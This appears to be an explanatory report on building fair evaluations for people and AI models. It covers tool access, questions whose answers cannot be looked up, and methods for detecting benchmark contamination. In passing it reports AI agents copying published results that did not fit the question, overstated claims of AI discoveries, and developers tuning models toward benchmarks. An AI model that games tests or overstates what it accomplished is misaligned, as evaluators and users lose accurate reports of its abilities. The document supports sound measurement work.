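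How the test format affects learning is uncertain. Permzadian and Cho (2025), in *Does Test Format Affect Learning?*, combined 44 results from 3,499 people and found no statistically significant difference between open-book and closed-book tests. They conclude that the two are comparably effective, but the confidence interval runs from three-quarters of a standard deviation in one direction to a third in the other, so the analysis could have missed a considerable advantage for either format. Their other 2025 review, *Does the Format of an Assessment (Closed Book or Open Book)*, found more consistent evidence that people forget less after a closed-book test. A hospital that wants its pharmacists to remember the most dangerous drug combinations therefore has a reason to keep some closed-book questions.

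### When the tool can write the answer

Since 2022, ABIM has let most of the physicians it certifies replace a supervised exam with the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment (LKA), which consists of 30 open-book questions every quarter for five years.

LKA scores seem to be related to how physicians practise. ABIM (2025) reported on more than 4,000 hospital physicians and found that patients of the top-scoring quarter had 4.1 fewer deaths within seven days per 1,000 admissions than patients of the bottom quarter. Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* objected that the deaths occurred in the two years before the physicians took the LKA, and that the physicians had chosen to enrol. It also objected that most of the study's authors worked for ABIM, and that these physicians have little control over who dies within a week.

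The timing would be a serious problem for a claim that taking the LKA saves lives. It matters less for the narrower claim that the LKA measures knowledge, which physicians presumably had before they took it. The last objection is harder to answer, but it applies less to ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026), because physicians decide which tests to order. Among patients of 7,089 general internists, 28.6% of those whose physician scored in the top quarter received at least one of 25 low-value services, compared with 31% of those whose physician scored in the bottom quarter.

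Both studies used scores from physicians who began the LKA in 2022 or 2023, before today's AI assistants existed. Physicians in the 2017 trial could read articles in UpToDate, but they still had to work out which parts applied to the patient. An AI assistant can take the whole case and return an answer with reasons.

Suppose one physician would score 80% alone, another would score 60%, and an assistant scores 95%. If both physicians copy the assistant's answer to every question, they both score about 95%, and the exam no longer shows which of them is stronger. If each copies its answers for a random half of the questions, they score 87.5% and 77.5%, which halves the gap. If only the weaker physician copies every answer, that physician scores 15 points higher than the stronger one. A reference work made the gap between strong and weak physicians slightly wider, but an assistant could close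 or even reverse it.

The figure of 95% is realistic. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) gave 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 specialty-training exams to several GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 models. The best score was 94.8%, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Question difficulty for people correlated only moderately with difficulty for the models (0.40). A question that separates strong and weak physicians may therefore not separate strong and weak models, and letting models search may not improve discrimination the way UpToDate did for people.

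Physicians now use AI assistants at work, which is a good reason to test how well they use them, but an ordinary exam does this badly. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, only about five questions in a hundred show whether the physician can catch its mistakes. An exam of that skill needs many more cases in which the assistant is wrong.

ABIM's current rules allow some use of AI. According to ABIM's *Internal Medicine Board Meeting Summary Spring 2026* (2026), physicians taking the LKA may use anything they would consult in practice except another person, but they may not copy full questions and answer choices anywhere, including into an AI tool. *Protecting the Validity of Assessment* (McDonald, 2026), by ABIM's president, lists pasting questions into AI tools alongside taking screenshots and sharing questions on forums. ABIM has suspended LKA access for a small number of physicians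 who broke its content-sharing rules and has told an even smaller number to take a supervised exam.

These rules protect the secrecy of the questions better than they control who does the reasoning. A physician who asks an assistant about "colchicine and clarithromycin in kidney disease" hasn't copied a full question, but may well get the full answer. A longer paraphrase is less clearly allowed, since ABIM's code of conduct for the LKA also forbids adapting questions or reproducing them in part. Time limits restrict how much a physician can read, but they do little to prevent the use of an assistant, which can often answer in seconds. ABIM's *LKA Enhancements in 2025* (2024) raised the limit from four minutes per question to five, although physicians were taking slightly less than two on average.

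OffSec, which certifies cybersecurity specialists, is stricter. It compares chatbots to help from a third party and bans them in all its exams but one. However, it doesn't require candidates to turn off Google's AI Overview, which shows AI-written answers to many searches. An examiner who wants to allow search but forbid AI help has to decide what to do about search engines that provide both.

### A procedure for choosing the tools

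An evaluator can start by writing down the claim they hope the test will support, such as "this pharmacist can spot dangerous prescriptions that the agent has missed". They can then list the tools the examinee will have at work and remove any that would do what the claim credits to the examinee. For this claim, the pharmacist keeps the drug reference but loses access to the agent and other AI assistants. If the claim is about how well the pharmacist and agent work together, the pharmacist keeps access to the agent.

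What remains will usually resemble one of four conditions.

| Condition | What a good score can support | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | The examinee can recall or work out the answers unaided | Memorized questions raise scores, and forgotten facts hide good reasoning |
| Fixed collection of documents | The examinee can find and apply what matters in these sources | The collection may be tidier than the sources used at work |
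| Filtered web, without known answer pages or AI assistants | The examinee can find, judge and apply sources on the web | Filters miss copies of the answers and block some useful pages |
| Open web | The examinee can get correct answers with everything the web offers | Leaked answers, AI assistants or other people may have done the work |

For a test of understanding, a fixed collection of documents is often the best default. Everyone has access to the same facts, so forgetting a detail matters less, and the evaluator can check in advance that no document gives away an answer. Some benchmarks for agents already work this way. The documents also stay the same from one test to the next, whereas web pages may disappear. The main drawback is that examinees don't have to decide which websites to trust. If that is an important part of the job, a filtered web is better, provided someone checks what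 the filter lets through.

The hospital might give pharmacists a short closed-book test on emergencies that leave no time to look anything up, and let them use the ward's drug references for the rest of the exam. The agent should have the tools it has on the ward, which means a fixed collection if the hospital limits it to the hospital's drug database.

Testing both with and without tools is worthwhile because it measures the tool gain. People remember questions they have already answered, so half the pharmacists could take set A closed-book and set B open-book, while the other half do the reverse. A model can take the same questions twice if it keeps no memory of the first run.

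With web search, the hospital's agent correctly answered 98 of the 100 questions whose answers were posted online and 70 of the other 100. Suppose that without search it gets 62 right in each group. Its tool gain is then 22 points overall, the average of 36 points on the posted questions and eight on the rest. The hospital should expect search to add about eight points on the ward. It should also count the questions the agent got right without search and wrong with it, because a modest overall gain can hide many new mistakes.

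Time limits need the same care. If looking things up adds 31 seconds to each question, as it did in the ABIM trial, a 60-question exam takes about half an hour longer. An examiner who keeps the closed-book time limit forces people to choose what to look up. Knowing when to check is a valuable skill on a busy ward, but the examiner should then describe the results as performance under time pressure. A pilot with two time limits will show how much the limit affects scores.

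For agents, the equivalent is a cap on searches, computing time or money. If the agent gets 65% with three searches per prescription and 74% with 30, the hospital should use the score for the cap it will use in practice. Someone who wants to show that an agent can't do a task, perhaps because the task is dangerous, needs to set a much higher cap. A low score under a low cap is weak evidence, since the next user may allow more.

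## Writing questions whose answers cannot be found

A pharmacist with a drug reference can answer the colchicine question in about a minute, because the ban is written on the label. A hospital testing whether its pharmacists and its agent understand drug interactions needs questions that the permitted tools help with but don't answer.

The best-known early attempt to write such questions was *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023), which described its questions as "Google-proof". Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions. Other experts in the same fields got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could use the whole web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. In 2023 that gap was good evidence that the questions required expertise. By the end of 2025 the best models scored above 90%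 on GPQA Diamond, a subset chosen for quality and difficulty, so the benchmark now does little to distinguish between them. "Google-proof" only ever described people with a search engine, and the questions have been public for three years. But testing a question on skilled people from outside the field is still a good way to learn whether people can look up the answer.

### From first draft to retirement

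The writer should start from the construct and state the inference that a correct answer should require. The facts used in the inference can be online, as long as the conclusion is not. For the hospital, the inference might be "given what a new drug does in the body, work out whether it is safe with the drugs this patient already takes".

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 research problems from physicists, who were asked for problems with solutions that were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the old answer gave no clue to the new one. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five-dimensional space-time to four. Someone solving it would normally find the paper, rework its equations and write a program to solve them. Two of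 the weaker agents, built on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on another problem when it had web access, but not without it: it took its starting data from a paper although the question specified different data. Copying from the papers would have earned credit if the questions had only asked for the published results.

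Next, the writer should search for the answer with every tool the examinee will have, including an AI agent if examinees can use one. Experts often don't know everything that is online about their own question. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but never posted. To choose the first ten questions, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) tried about 20 candidates on AI models and kept only those for which the models didn't find an existing answer. Even so, a model answered one question by citing a brief proof sketch that the question's author had once put on a personal homepage. On another question, a model produced a better solution than the author, Tamara Kolda, who then searched and found the main idea in an earlier paper.

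For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) again had contributors try their problems on several models, and dropped two of the problems. A model answered one with an immediate reduction to a known result, and an AI search found a reference from which the answer to the other quickly followed.

A pilot group of capable people who lack the expertise then tries the question, with the same tools and enough time. If they do about as well as experts, the question probably tests search or general ability. A few experts should try it too, since a question that everyone gets wrong may be a bad question.

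Somebody who hasn't seen the answer key should also solve the question. Chandra and colleagues at first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems that it had solved correctly. The experts looked again because Astra's answers differed from theirs, found subtle errors in their own solutions, and raised its final score to 49 out of 50. If an examinee had made the same mistake as the key, it would have been marked correct and nobody would have had a reason to check. An independent solution obtained before the test can catch errors in either case. It can also expose ambiguity. An analysis after the final runs showed that two of the physics problems hadn't fully specified their conventions, so the graders had to accept more than one answer.

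Until the test, the writer has to keep the question private, including from the companies whose models help check it. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues turned off the setting that shares chats for training, but noted that Google would still keep the data for three days and OpenAI for 30 days. The second round used a service with zero data retention. The hospital faces the same problem during the test if its agent sends each question to an outside company's servers. It should get a no-retention agreement or treat the question as exposed after one use.

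Evaluators should retire exposed questions. First Proof publishes its problems and solutions after each round and doesn't reuse them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used First Proof material to test AI proof-checkers with web search switched on, and had to block GitHub and First Proof's website and then audit the pages the agents visited. Retired questions are still good for practice, and evaluators can compare scores on old and fresh questions to look for training contamination.

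### Rewriting the colchicine question

Suppose the hospital tries three versions of the question on 12 pharmacists and 12 science graduates with no training in pharmacy. Everyone has the ward's drug reference and a search engine without AI answers.

| Version | Pharmacists right | Graduates right |
|---|---|---|
| A: kidney disease, colchicine and clarithromycin | 12 | 11 |
| B: an invented antibiotic, with an awkward data sheet | 5 | 3 |
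| C: three invented antibiotics, with a plain data sheet | 10 | 3 |

Version A is the original, and the graduates find the answer on the label.

For version B, the writer replaces clarithromycin with an invented antibiotic, so no web page can have the answer. The question comes with a data sheet. Examinees could match the phrase "strong CYP3A4 inhibitor" to the label, so the sheet instead shows that the antibiotic caused a sixfold rise in exposure to midazolam, a sedative that CYP3A4 clears. (The FDA counts a fivefold rise or more as strong inhibition.) The writer also replaces the words "kidney disease" with the chart of the 78-year-old woman whose creatinine looks normal. The sheet gives its results as logarithms to make the question harder still.

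Nobody can look up the answer to version B, but it's a poor question because most of the pharmacists, seven in all, fail it as well. When the hospital asks those seven to explain their answers, it finds that four understood the danger but misread the logarithms. Two others spent their time searching for the drug and decided it must have been withdrawn from sale.

This is a fair objection to novel questions in general. Novelty can make a question harder or stranger in ways unrelated to the construct, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. The pilot reveals this problem because people who have the ability still do badly, and their explanations show where they went wrong.

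Examinees taking Version C learn that the drugs are invented and see the measurements as ordinary multiples. They must decide which of three antibiotics the label's ban would cover. The first raises midazolam exposure sixfold. The second doubles exposure to digoxin, a heart drug, but does not change midazolam exposure. The third changes neither. The ban also covers drugs that block P-gp, a protein that pumps colchicine out of cells, and a rise in digoxin exposure is a standard sign that a drug blocks it. The first two antibiotics are therefore banned for this patient, and the third is not. Someone guessing "banned" or "not banned" for each has one chance in eight of getting all three right.

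Most of the graduates who fail look up the enzyme and overlook the pump. Even with only 12 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as ten versus three about 1% of the time. The writer can now swap the drugs' properties to produce variants, which are also useful as follow-up questions.

Real benchmarks also contain questions like version B. One problem in TheoPhysEval, which no agent solved, asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution involves some play on the terms in the question, and that the problem's creator had information the agents lacked. They kept it because researchers do sometimes have to make sense of imprecise data. That skill is reasonable to test, but failing this problem is weak evidence about whether an agent can do the calculations that make up the rest of the set.

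### Four sources of new questions

The hospital's version C relies on invented drugs. Evaluators can also use problems that experts have solved but not published, events after the model's training, or unsolved research problems.

| Type of question | Cost | Useful life | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished problems | High, because experts have to write and check them | Until the solution gets out or models master that level | Often tests adapting a known method more than finding a new one |
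| Events after training | Low, and partly automatic | Until developers train a model on later data | Blocks recall but not search |
| Invented rules or languages | Cheap to write, but needs careful piloting | Long, if the writer can keep changing the rules | May say little about the real subject |
| Open research problems | Cheap to collect, often expensive to grade | Until someone solves the problem or finds an old solution | Can't separate examinees who all score near zero |

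Unpublished problems take a lot of expert time to write and grade. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few suitable questions a year, and the second round of First Proof needed 30 referees to grade 39 AI solutions. Problems at a given level of difficulty also soon stop being hard for AI systems. In February 2026, the best public systems struggled with many of the first ten questions when given one attempt at each. By June, at least one of four systems had solved seven of the ten new problems. In October, according to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the third set on its own. ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that calls several models many times, solved nine, and every problem was solved by at least one system. The problems were different each time, and the maximum length of the human proofs had risen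 from about five pages to 12.

An unpublished answer can also be close to a published one. Richard Schwartz contributed a second-round problem about Möbius bands, loops of paper with a half-twist, that was a variation on a theorem he had already published. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve it fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might work on it for years. Three AI systems solved it, all by translating the earlier proof, and several solutions borrowed its wording without citing it. Recognizing that an old proof applies and adapting it correctly takes understanding, but inventing the proof is a different ability, and an evaluator should decide in advance which of the two the score is meant to measure.

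Turning off search doesn't remove this dependence on earlier work. The physics agents took the test once with web search and once without.

| Agent's model | With search | Without search | Tool gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 4 |
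| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | −10 |

With one run in each condition, these differences could easily be due to chance. They are surprisingly small, given that many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers that weren't included in the question. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the physics literature, which would mean that a closed-book test can still measure what a model has read.

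Asking about recent events is a direct way to keep models from answering from memory. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues describe RealMath, a benchmark that takes its questions from papers posted after the tested models' training data ends. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes another benchmark, for which a language model writes questions from the abstracts of papers. Both methods take little work, but they are better suited to closed-book tests because the answers are on the web from the first day, and an agent with search may only have to find the paper. In an open-book test, the writer should ask for something that follows from the new material without appearing in it. For example, the hospital could use the label of a drug approved last month and ask how the drug would affect a patient on five other medicines.

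Invented rules can keep a question from being answered by memory or search. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described made-up languages to several older language models without giving examples of correct output. One prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English, described them as the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story in that language. A second prompt gave the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. A model that merely echoed its prompt should use many rare pairs in both stories. In the median story by GPT-4o, rare pairs made up 57% of all letter pairs after the first prompt and 0.2% after the second. Llama, a model without instruction training, showed no reliable difference between the two.

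The team also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 distinctive strings from its prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. To limit irrelevant difficulty, the team kept counting and mathematics out of the rules, since people can master a language without them. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some models can follow the meaning of an unfamiliar instruction, and say this is not evidence of human-equivalent understanding. It also isn't evidence that a model can prescribe safely. A hospital can learn more from invented rules that stay close to the job, as the imaginary antibiotics do.

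### When an open problem is still a retrieval test

Unsolved problems are appealing as questions because there should be no answer to find, but someone may have solved a problem listed as unsolved without the list's maintainers noticing.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems (eWeek, *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*). According to The Decoder, "open" on the website only meant that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had done the searches, described the result accurately in *Early science acceleration experiments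 with GPT-5* (2025), as locating published solutions to ten problems not previously marked as known. They point out that mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that were already solved, so the searches were useful even though they weren't evidence that GPT-5 could prove the results itself.

This kind of mistake is common enough to affect a benchmark. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screened 700 of the conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open, and human experts evaluated the output. The project settled 13, of which five seemed to be new solutions and eight were already in the literature. Counting all 13 as discoveries would have more than doubled the AI's record. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI, had to drop one problem because its answer was already published. Problems that are open when selected may not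 stay open for long either, and the collection reclassified four others after they were solved in 2026.

In other cases AI undoubtedly went beyond the literature. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and by October, as Chandra and colleagues note, AI agents had also solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, of which the company counts 63% as fully solved. OpenAI supplied a complete computer-checkable proof for 42% of the problems, and within days it had withdrawn three of its other claimed results and repaired 14. Bloom, who had objected to the claims about GPT-5, takes the newer results seriously. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems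 solved by AI were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques, but they call the solutions to the unit distance conjecture and two other problems a watershed, because those three were famous and the subject of numerous papers.

If specialists have worked on a famous problem for decades and keep publishing partial results, a complete solution is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, so an evaluator can be fairly confident that there is no answer to look up. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore chose 68 open problems that Bloom considered the most interesting and apparently difficult. Each AI had a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% and four other models resolved none. The test is hard to pass by recall, but it doesn't show which of those four models is best. It also requires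 skill with Lean, so a model could find a correct argument and still fail. Even a valid new proof may contain few new ideas, because a famous problem can sometimes be solved with a small, overlooked change to an existing method.

Unpublished work is harder to rule out than forgotten papers. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The new system's function was still unknown in early October. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying,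 and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them (The New York Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

If Anthropic is right about the transcripts, the Copenhagen team's chats could not have supplied the answer, and the two groups may have found the same thing independently. It would still be unclear how much people steered the agents. A literature search can't settle either question, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished and the amount of guidance depends on what Anthropic's staff typed. An outsider would need the prompts, the agents' traces and evidence about the training data.

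First Proof controlled some of this in advance in its second round. In the first round, anyone could attempt the ten questions, and OpenAI said its staff had sometimes suggested strategies to the model and had picked the best of a few attempts on some problems. In the second round, the organizers ran every test themselves and gave the models no human help. They also asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system beforehand, except through the service that kept no data.

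## Finding out whether a model was trained on the questions

New questions are expensive to write, so most evaluators also use public ones. The hospital needs to know whether a model was trained on those questions before trusting its score on them.

### How a question gets into the training data

The colchicine question could end up in the training data even if nobody posts the exam with its key. A student might retell the question on a forum, or a tutor might write a blog post explaining why the answer is no. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) calls word-for-word copies "exact contamination" and reworded ones "syntactic contamination". Translated copies are even harder to find, because a search for the English wording will miss them.

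Questions can also enter the training data after the main round of training, when developers train the model further on example answers and ratings of its output. A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without showing it any of the questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, suggest that some developers collect training problems similar to the benchmark's, or use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model.

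Developers can search their own training data for the test questions, but outsiders usually can't, so they have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) describes the problem as hardest for closed models, whose makers don't disclose what they trained on. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, no single method covers every type of contamination.

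### Searching the text and questioning the model

Developers usually look for text overlap, meaning runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a question as suspicious if matching eight-word runs cover more than 80% of it. For *IronLLM* (2026), a small language model, the developers used five-word runs and gave rare words more weight. They also searched for reworded copies by comparing meanings, but only in the smaller collection of example answers used late in training, so they could have missed a paraphrase in the main collection. Overlap can also raise false alarms. For example, an exam question that quotes an FDA label will match the label, which a model is supposed to learn from.

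An outsider can give the model the first half of a question and ask for the rest. If the model continues a long, oddly worded question exactly, it has almost certainly seen the text. Failure is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, since a model can learn an answer without being able to recite the question. A related test hides one of the wrong answer choices and asks the model to fill it in, which is hard to do by deduction because wrong choices are fairly arbitrary. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 exactly reproduced the hidden choice 57% of the time on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark.

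Benchmark designers can prepare for this problem by putting a marker in their files, a string that nobody would write by chance. A model that reproduces the marker has probably trained on a copy of the file or on something that quotes it. The method misses copies with the marker removed and forum posts that restate the questions.

Other tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which tend to be higher for text from its training. Unusually high probabilities are therefore a warning sign, although ordinary phrasing also gets high probabilities. One test compares the probability of the whole benchmark in its published order with its probability in shuffled orders. The order is arbitrary, so a model that assigns a higher probability to the published order was probably trained on the file. These tests need access to the probabilities, which many companies don't provide, and *Beyond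 the Black Box* (2026) warns that later training based on human ratings can erase the signal. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested existing detectors on 25 open models and found that the detectors solved only 201 of 335 detection challenges, or 60%.

Contamination scores need a baseline. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports scores between 26% and 71% for four small models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Pythia, an older model, scored about 15% on the same measure, which makes those figures less worrying, though the difference is still large. When the researchers redefined the arithmetic operators in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and left the rest of the wording unchanged, the score fell to zero for every model.

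### Writing a parallel test

A more direct approach is to write new questions that resemble the old ones and see whether the score drops. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k. The researchers matched these to the originals by number of steps and size of answer, and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

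The new problems don't seem to have been harder. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets.

Models that had probably memorized some of the test could still reason. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored six points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Contamination also explained only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed almost no drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned GSM8K's text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the solutions reached it through another model that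 graded its reasoning steps during training.

### Changing the numbers or the wording

Altering an existing question takes less work than writing a new one. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the originals than on the typical altered set. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more. When a problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five were smaller than average, some models subtracted the five. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

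The evidence for that conclusion has since weakened. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models without treating 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent problems. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The altered problems also had larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, only four of the eight changes remained significant. For two models, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned from training data. With only 100 underlying problems, the test could easily miss a real drop of a few points, so the other models may still have been trained on the questions.

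The experiment with irrelevant remarks had a different problem, which is that some of the remarks may have been relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original remarks were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked the remarks and judged only 117 of them irrelevant. A second price for the same item, for example, is ambiguous because a sensible reader might take it into account. On the 117, the models lost between zero and two points, which was indistinguishable from no loss. The filter may have kept the easiest remarks, but a second AI checker that kept three times as many led to the same conclusion.

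Distorting a question's text makes it harder to read, so a drop in accuracy afterward is poor evidence that a model memorized the original. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from the AIME competition in 13 ways. Models coped fairly well with word substitutions that kept the structure, but openly available models did badly on distorted text. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost 52% of its accuracy on average, although other leading closed models generally held up.

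Recent comparisons with new questions have mostly favoured the leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about scientific charts. Most of the benchmark's questions and answers were in the training data as text, yet every model tested scored higher on new versions of the questions, according to *Section 6*, an outside summary. For SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks from public projects, an AI auditor estimated how likely it was that the model had memorized each solution. The auditor ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce, according to *SWE-bench*, from the same set of summaries. Mythos Preview kept its lead however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspect solutions. This suggests that memorization doesn't explain the lead, although an auditor from the same family of models could have blind spots.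 However, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that version of the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a replacement.

### Memorized steps in written reasoning

A model can recite parts of its answer to a question it hasn't seen before. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this token by token in the reasoning that models write before they answer. Tokens are the words or word fragments that a model produces one after another.

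At each step, Li and colleagues took the 20 tokens to which the model gave the highest probabilities. They ranked these tokens by probability, and again by how often each one followed the preceding words in the training data. A strong correlation between the two rankings suggests that the model was continuing a common phrase. They made similar calculations for links with words in the question and with earlier parts of the answer. In one example, a model counting fruit in a list wrongly wrote that a name appeared five times. The correlation was 0.81 for the immediately preceding words and 0.03 for words in the question, so the model may have written "5" because it often follows "appearing".

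The preceding words were the most common source of error, and the dominant source for up to 67% of wrong tokens. These are correlations, and a common continuation is often also the right one. The method needs a model with searchable training data, such as OLMo 2, which Li and colleagues used. The hospital therefore couldn't apply it to most commercial models. But the results show why an evaluator shouldn't treat memorization as a yes-or-no property of a question.

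### Twelve models and the questions they could reconstruct

A November 2026 study of public medical exam questions by Nananukul and Kejriwal shows how hard it is to interpret signs that a model is familiar with a question. They tested 14 models and studied memorization in 12 of them, a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers.

Each of the 12 models answered 2,576 questions, first with the answer choices and then without them. Each model also saw the choices alone and had to reconstruct the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the reconstruction tested the same knowledge as the original. The models' success rates ranged from 9% to 27%.

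| Average accuracy | Questions the model could reconstruct | Questions it could not | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 |
| Free answers | 62.9% | 48.4% | 14.5 |

All 12 models did better on the questions they could reconstruct. The gap looks twice as large for free answers, but multiple-choice scores have less room to rise. Measured in odds, the advantage is about the same in both rows, at roughly 1.8 times. Even if the whole gap were due to memory, removing it would lower the average multiple-choice score only from 82.3% to 81.0%. (The true effect could be larger, because a model may remember questions that it can't reconstruct.)

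Reconstructing a question doesn't prove that the model remembers it. If the choices are four gout drugs, anyone who knows medicine can guess that the question is about treating gout. Two AI raters examined 120 of the accepted reconstructions and judged that 107 could be inferred from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge. They found no distinctive details of the original questions in any of the 120, but the models had been told to write short questions without invented details, which left little room for any. In a separate check, the models saw the first half of each of 180 questions and tried to complete it. Telling them which benchmark a question came from made no difference on average, and only 10 of 2,160 completions matched the original nearly word for word.

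A model that recognizes a question isn't necessarily reciting the answer. *ReverseMath* (2026) notes that memorization and reasoning can coexist in a model, so it may still work out the answer.

Familiar questions may also just be easier. A question about a well-known drug is easier both to reconstruct from its answer choices and to answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by comparing different models on the same question. The odds of a correct answer were only 1.07 times as high for models that could reconstruct the question as for models that couldn't, a difference well within chance. This is the strongest reason to doubt that memory produced the 7.4-point gap.

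They also looked at questions that a developer's larger model answered correctly and its smaller model got wrong. The larger models reconstructed these 6.5 points less often than questions in general, and the difference went the same way for all six developers. The larger models' advantage was therefore on less familiar questions, whereas an advantage from memorization should show up on more familiar ones. However, these questions were probably harder than average, since the smaller models had failed them, and harder questions may be harder to reconstruct.

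### Separating memory from difficulty

A model may score lower on new questions because it was trained on the old ones or because the new ones are harder. To separate these causes, an evaluator can give both sets to someone who can't have memorized either.

Suppose the hospital is considering a second model and tests it without tools on 200 public questions and 200 new ones. The hospital also gives both sets to pharmacists who have seen neither, and to an older model whose training ended before the public questions appeared.

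| | Public questions | New questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 90% | 76% | 14 |
| Pharmacists | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| Older model | 60% | 50% | 10 |

The new questions turn out to be harder for everyone. The hospital subtracts the pharmacists' drop from the model's:

(90 − 76) − (80 − 70) = 4 points

This is called a difference of differences. The older model gives the same result, so most of the 14-point drop seems to be due to difficulty. If the pharmacists had scored 79% on the new questions, the excess would have been 13 points, and the hospital would have had good reason to suspect contamination.

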